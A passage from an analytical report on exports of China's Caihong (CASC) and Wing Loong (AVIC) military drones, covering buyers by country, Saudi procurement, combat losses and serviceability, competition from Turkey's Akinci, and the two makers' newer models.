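There is no documented case of CASC or AVIC winning an export contract by undercutting the other. Wang said that one Middle Eastern customer compared products from the United States, Europe, Israel and Russia before choosing the CH-4. He did not mention the Wing Loong. The two makers could compete on price in customers' tenders, but Aerospace CH UAV does not name its rivals or publish their bids.

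Its margins leave room for price cuts. The gross margin on Aerospace CH UAV's overseas sales fell by 4.4 percentage points in the year to the first half of 2026, as costs rose faster than revenue. Competition from AVIC could have contributed, but so could Turkish competition, more expensive parts or a change in the mix of products. Price competition may be easier to see inside China, where AVIC UAS's sponsors say the armed forces are moving from single-supplier purchases towards tenders.

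## What the buyers' record shows

Seven countries in the Middle East, Africa and Asia have reportedly used both Caihong drones and Wing Loongs, but there is good evidence of purchases from both makers only for Saudi Arabia and Pakistan. Up to early 2020, AVIC won most orders from the Middle East, while CASC led in Africa outside Egypt. AVIC has since gained African customers, and several of the two makers' largest buyers have also turned to Turkey.

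### Who bought which family

Alden and colleagues give the fullest breakdown by buyer and model, which they took from SIPRI's register in early 2020. Several later additions come from press reports. AIN's *China Is Serious About Exporting UCAVs* (2018) mentions CH drones in Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, and Gosselin-Malo's *China's new maritime combat drone poised for global success* (2026) lists Algeria, Morocco and Nigeria among Wing Loong operators.

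The brackets in the table give the number ordered and the year of the order, because most delivery years are missing. "Strong" evidence means a recorded order or contract plus separate evidence that the aircraft are in service. "Moderate" means only an entry in SIPRI's register.

| Fleet | Buyer | CH models | Wing Loong models | Earliest sign of delivery | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Saudi Arabia | CH-4 (5, 2014) | I (15, 2014), II (50, 2017), 10B (2024) | CH-4 by March 2017 | Strong for both |
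| Both | Pakistan | CH-3 (5, 2015) | I (5, 2015) | Unknown | Moderate for both |
| Both | Algeria | CH-3 (5, 2017), CH-4 (5, 2017) | Model unknown | Unknown | CH moderate, Wing Loong press only |
| Both | Nigeria | CH-3 (5, 2014) | Model unknown | CH-3 by February 2016 | CH strong, Wing Loong press only |
| Both | United Arab Emirates | CH-4 (number unknown) | I (25, 2011), II (15, 2017) | Wing Loong in the mid-2010s | Wing Loong strong, CH press only |
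| Both | Egypt | CH-3 or CH-4 (number unknown) | I (10, 2016), II (32, 2018) | Wing Loong II by May 2020 | Wing Loong strong, CH press only |
| Both | Ethiopia | CH-4 (number unknown) | II (number unknown) | Unknown | Press only for both |
| CH only | Iraq | CH-4 (12, 2014) | – | By February 2018 | Strong |
| CH only | Jordan | CH-4 (6, 2015) | – | 2016 | Strong |
| CH only | Myanmar | CH-3 (12, 2013) | – | By February 2018 | Strong |
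| CH only | Sudan | CH-3 (5, 2014), CH-4 (5, 2015) | – | Unknown | Moderate |
| CH only | Turkmenistan | CH-3 (2, 2015) | – | Unknown | Moderate |
| CH only | Indonesia | CH-4 (8, 2017) | – | Unknown | Disputed |
| Wing Loong only | Uzbekistan | – | I (5, 2013) | Unknown | Moderate |
| Wing Loong only | Kazakhstan | – | I (3, 2015) | Unknown | Moderate |
| Wing Loong only | Morocco | – | Model unknown | Unknown | Press only |
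| Wing Loong only | Côte d'Ivoire | – | II (at least 2, 2024) | August 2026 | Strong |

Sources disagree about which model Indonesia bought. Madhavan says it bought six Wing Loongs, and Gosselin-Malo also counts it among Wing Loong operators, but Alden and colleagues list it under the CH-4. The CH-4 seems more likely because Alden and colleagues are breaking down SIPRI's data, whereas Madhavan mentions the Wing Loong only in passing. Madhavan also lists 20 Chinese drones for Laos and nine for Congo, without naming the models.

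The orders that Alden and colleagues list add up to 160 Wing Loongs and 75 CH-3s and CH-4s. In the Middle East, including Egypt, AVIC led by 147 to 23. In the rest of Africa, CASC led by 25 to none. CASC also led in Asia, by 27 to 13, but that lead is doubtful because the study identifies the model of only ten of Pakistan's 25 Chinese drones. If the other 15 were all Wing Loongs, AVIC would lead in Asia by 28 to 27.

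CASC may have since lost its lead in Africa. Madhavan's totals for Algeria and Nigeria, also from SIPRI, are 23 aircraft higher than the 2020 figures. If all 23 were Wing Loongs, AVIC would have nearly caught up even without its newer customers. One of these is Côte d'Ivoire, whose armed forces released a video in August 2026 showing two Wing Loong IIs at Bouaké Air Base. Binnie reports in *Côte d'Ivoire unveils Wing Loong II UAVs* that the country's defence minister signed a contract with CATIC, AVIC's trading company, in 2024.

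### Why some countries bought both

A country might buy both families because the makers competed for each order, because different services chose their own aircraft, or because it did not want to depend on one supplier. Some countries may simply have wanted drones of different sizes. Pakistan's CH-3s have a take-off weight of 640 kg, a little over half that of its Wing Loong I drones. Nigeria also started with CH-3s. If it later wanted a larger drone, CASC could have offered the CH-4, so a Wing Loong purchase would mean AVIC had won a customer from CASC.

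Two CH-4s crashed in Algeria during evaluation flights in 2013 and 2014, and Alden and colleagues write that Algeria then decided against the model. But their table lists an Algerian order for five CH-4s in 2017. Algeria may have changed its mind, or one of the two statements may be wrong.

Little evidence suggests that countries own both makers' drones because different branches of their militaries chose different suppliers. In Saudi Arabia, which has the best-documented mixed fleet, the air force flies both the CH-4B and the Wing Loong II, according to Jennings's *Saudi signs for Akinci UAVs in record deal with Turkey*.

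### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia ordered from both makers in 2014, taking five CH-4s and 15 Wing Loong Is. Its air force bases a CH-4B squadron, No. 202, at King Khalid Air Base in the country's south-west.

In February 2017 the Saudi state investment company TAQNIA signed a protocol with CASC's export agent, ALIT, for a drone production line, according to The New Arab's *China to open first drone factory in Saudi Arabia*. In March a state research body, the King Abdulaziz City for Science and Technology, agreed with CASC to set up a plant for CH drones. Weeks later, AIN's *Saudi Arabia Buying and Building Chinese Armed Drones* (2017) identified Saudi Arabia as the buyer of a large number of Wing Loong IIs. Saudi media put the number at 300.

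Observers had trouble distinguishing the Saudi deals. Quwa (2017), a defence news site, thought the largest order had gone to CASC and expected most Saudi drones to be CH models because of the production licence. DSIAC, a US defence information centre, wrote that the same plant would build CASC's CH-4Bs and assemble AVIC's Wing Loong IIs. By early 2020, however, SIPRI's register listed 50 Wing Loong IIs for Saudi Arabia and still only the original five CH-4s.

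It is unclear how many drones the CASC factory has produced. Alden and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it had opened and was making CH-4s, but gave no production figures. Wang, the CASC executive, said in 2025 that the two assembly lines his academy had delivered abroad were "still running". He did not name the host countries, though Saudi Arabia is an obvious candidate. Local assembly could help explain why Wang counts more than 100 CH-4s delivered abroad, while SIPRI's register listed orders for only 41 by early 2020.

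Saudi Arabia also sought drone partners other than the two makers. Saudi Gazette's *Saudi-Chinese pact to build drone factory in Kingdom* (2022) describes a drone venture involving the Saudi company ACES. Madhavan identifies the Chinese partner in a Saudi joint venture for drone components as China Electronics Technology Group, another state company.

AVIC won the next known order for Chinese drones. Parakala (2024) reported that a CATIC representative at a Riyadh arms show in February 2024 said the Wing Loong-10B would soon enter service with the Saudi air force. The Chinese state broadcaster CCTV confirmed in February 2026 that Saudi Arabia was the model's first foreign customer, according to Liang. Neither statement gives the number of aircraft or a delivery date.

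Saudi purchases look most like hedging. In 2017 the kingdom signed the factory agreement with CASC and placed the larger order with AVIC, and it has kept adding suppliers since. It may also have played the two makers off against each other, but that is impossible to establish without the bids.

### Combat use, serviceability and losses

The CH-4 has the worst reported serviceability. AIN reported that Iraq had used its CH-4s in combat, but gave no number of strikes. By 2019 maintenance problems had left only one of Iraq's ten CH-4s able to fly missions, according to a US inspector general's report cited in Al-Monitor's *How Iran war is giving China an opening in Gulf drone market* (2026). Jordan put all six of its CH-4Bs up for sale the same year, about three years after acquiring them. Alden and colleagues say Jordan cited "performance" issues.

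Jordan's CH-4s came up again in 2020, when Libya's UN-recognised government accused Jordan of sending Wing Loongs to the rebel commander Khalifa Haftar. Jordan replied that it had no Wing Loongs, according to Binnie's *Libya's GNA says Jordan sold UAVs to its enemy*.

The drone specialist Seth Frantzman told Al-Monitor that China's large drones had often disappointed in the Middle East because drones there need to be rugged enough for the desert. He was speaking of Chinese drones in general, so his comment is not evidence that AVIC's are better. Iraq's figure could reflect a shortage of spare parts or technicians as much as a weakness in the CH-4.

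Wing Loongs have more publicly reported losses than Caihongs, mostly in places where they came under fire. In Libya, the Emirates flew Wing Loong IIs in support of Haftar, whose opponents flew Turkish Bayraktar TB2s. A UN report quoted in DefenseMirror's *Libyan Military Destroys Haftar Forces’ Pantsir Air Defense Systems, Wing Loong Drones* found that the Wing Loong II could deliver more than eight times as much explosive weight as the TB2. The Wing Loong II also had a satellite link covering the whole country.

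Aviation Safety Network, an accident database, lists six Wing Loongs destroyed in Libya between August 2019 and June 2020. Users submit these entries, and those for the January and April 2020 losses carry a warning that little or no information is available. The first loss is better established because Janes identified the aircraft as a Wing Loong II from its winglets in a photograph.

Wreckage does not always show what brought a drone down. Drone Wars UK's *Libyan war sees record number of drones brought down to earth* counted 14 large drones lost by the two sides combined in April and May 2020. All 14 were claimed as shootdowns, but some of the wrecks were almost complete, so missiles may not have hit them.

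In Yemen, a Saudi Wing Loong II killed the Houthi leader Saleh al-Sammad in April 2018, according to Alden and colleagues. The more recent loss reports there vary in quality:

- On 29 April 2024 an Emirati Wing Loong came down over Shabwah. Drone Wars UK's *MALE performance anxiety* (2024) lists it as a shootdown.
- On 2 March 2026 a Wing Loong II crashed in Abyan after evading a Houthi missile. Local sources quoted in South24 Center's *Drone Believed to Be Saudi Crashes in Abyan* (2026) thought it was Saudi.
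- On 14 July 2026 the Houthis claimed to have shot down a Saudi Wing Loong II over Al-Bayda, but they released no evidence, according to Janes' *Akinci UAV crashes in Yemen for first time*.

Iran also said it had shot down a Wing Loong II over Shiraz in April 2026. According to Liu, in *Iran demands explanations from Saudis and UAE*, Iran demanded an explanation from Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, which both fly the model. It remains unclear which of them was operating the drone.

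CASC's own figures cover combat use. According to Zhao (2025), in *Chinese drones hailed by foreign clients*, Wang said that Caihong drones had flown nearly 12,000 combat sorties and fired more than 2,000 munitions, with a hit rate of 98.2 percent. Even if the hit rate is accurate, a fleet could match it with most of its aircraft grounded. The rate also depends on what CASC counts as a hit and whether customers report their misses.

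The available figure for Saudi Wing Loong IIs is also hard to interpret. Gosselin-Malo writes that the fleet had reportedly logged 5,000 flight hours by 2024, an average of only 100 hours over several years for each of the 50 aircraft in SIPRI's register. The fleet may have flown very little, many of the aircraft may not have arrived, or the figure may cover only some of them.

None of these numbers gives a reliability rate. A common measure is losses per 100,000 flight hours, but the hours that Wing Loongs flew in Libya are not public. The six reported losses would give a rate of 120 if the drones flew 5,000 hours, or 30 if they flew 20,000. Either rate would include shootdowns, which depend heavily on the enemy's air defences. Iraq's one-in-ten figure is the share of a fleet that was fit to fly at one time, so it cannot be compared with a loss rate.

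The two families' known losses may also differ because some crashes are easier to hide. People film wreckage in enemy territory, but an air force can keep quiet about an accident at its own base. Drone Wars UK describes its *Drone crash database* as almost certainly incomplete. AIN suggested that Chinese secrecy conditions or buyers' embarrassment could explain why so little feedback from operators was public.

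### Repeat orders and the turn to Turkey

Customers' later purchases can indicate whether they were satisfied, although politics and budgets matter too. Wang said that repeat customers had placed most of the academy's orders in the two years to May 2025, and that one had bought its drones four times. He did not name them. Sudan is a repeat customer, having ordered CH-3s in 2014 and CH-4s in 2015. Iraq may be another, despite its maintenance trouble, because its total rose from 12 Chinese drones in the 2020 list to 20 in Madhavan's.

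AVIC's repeat customers are easier to identify. Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates each ordered the Wing Loong I and then the Wing Loong II, and Saudi Arabia later ordered the 10B.

All three have since acquired Turkish drones too, as have Algeria and Morocco, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish drones enter fleets across Arab states*, a summary of a Forbes analysis from August 2026. The main competitor to the larger Chinese models is the Akinci, a twin-engined armed drone made by the Turkish company Baykar. By October 2026, countries in Africa, Asia and the Middle East had spent $6.81 billion on 218 of them, according to Shephard's *Akinci*.

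Shephard attributes the Turkish exports to flexibility, price and Turkey's independent supply chain. Low price alone doesn't fully explain why customers who could have bought Chinese drones chose Turkish ones, because the Akinci sales average about $31 million per aircraft, roughly three times the Caihong average. The Akinci is much larger than a CH-4, however, and its contracts may include more local industry and support.

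Politics and local production explain more of the Gulf purchases. According to the Forbes analysis, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates moved towards Turkish models as their relations with Ankara improved. Saudi Arabia's 2023 Akinci contract included technology transfer, and Binnie reports in *Local production agreements signed for Saudi Bayraktar Akinci UAVs* that Saudi companies are to produce up to 70 percent of the drones locally. CASC had offered the kingdom a factory six years earlier, so the promise of local assembly was not enough to stop Saudi Arabia from buying Turkish drones.

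Turkey also had a success to advertise, since its TB2s helped defeat Haftar's offensive against Tripoli in 2020. By August 2026, satellite images showed at least two Akincis at an air base Haftar controlled. But the Akinci can be shot down too. In July 2026 the Houthis released a video of a burning Saudi Akinci, twelve days after their unsupported claim about the Wing Loong II.

Gulf customers seem to be adding Turkish drones without giving up Chinese ones. Saudi Arabia ordered the Wing Loong-10B after ordering the Turkish Akinci, and the loss of a Wing Loong II over Shiraz in 2026 shows that at least one Gulf state was still sending that model on dangerous missions.

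### What CASC and AVIC now offer

CASC is promoting the CH-9 to existing and new customers. The academy says the drone has a take-off weight of five tonnes and can carry 490 kg of weapons, including anti-ship missiles and torpedoes, for up to 40 hours. That payload is less than half the 1,200 kg advertised for the smaller CH-5, which supports the suspicion that the CH-5 figure includes more than weapons. Wang compared the CH-9 to the American MQ-9 and said he was discussing three export projects with potential customers in the Middle East.

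He also described the academy's two overseas assembly lines as a first for a Chinese maker of military drones. The lines help CASC appeal to governments that want local industry, although CASC has not published what either line produces.

AVIC's main offer to air forces is the Wing Loong-10B, which flies higher and faster than the older Wing Loongs. The missiles AVIC displayed with it in Egypt included two air-to-air types and one designed to attack radars, according to Liang. If Beijing approves these weapons for export, the drone could do jobs that earlier Wing Loongs were not built for. The CATIC representative in Riyadh had said that the export version would carry different payloads from the Chinese one.

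AVIC brought a model of the Wing Loong X to the Singapore Airshow in February 2026 to attract Asia-Pacific countries that want to watch large areas of sea and attack ships and submarines, according to Rahmat (2026), in *Singapore Airshow 2026*. AVIC had earlier shown a prototype with torpedoes and pods for dropping sonobuoys, floating sensors that detect submarines by sound, but it gave no details of the payload in Singapore.

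The analyst Federico Borsari told Gosselin-Malo that some Wing Loong operators could buy the new model to support their navies. The CH-9 competes for the same naval sales, but Turkey has already won one of the most valuable customers, Saudi Arabia. When the kingdom ordered the Turkish Akinci for its navy and air force, the navy had no drones.
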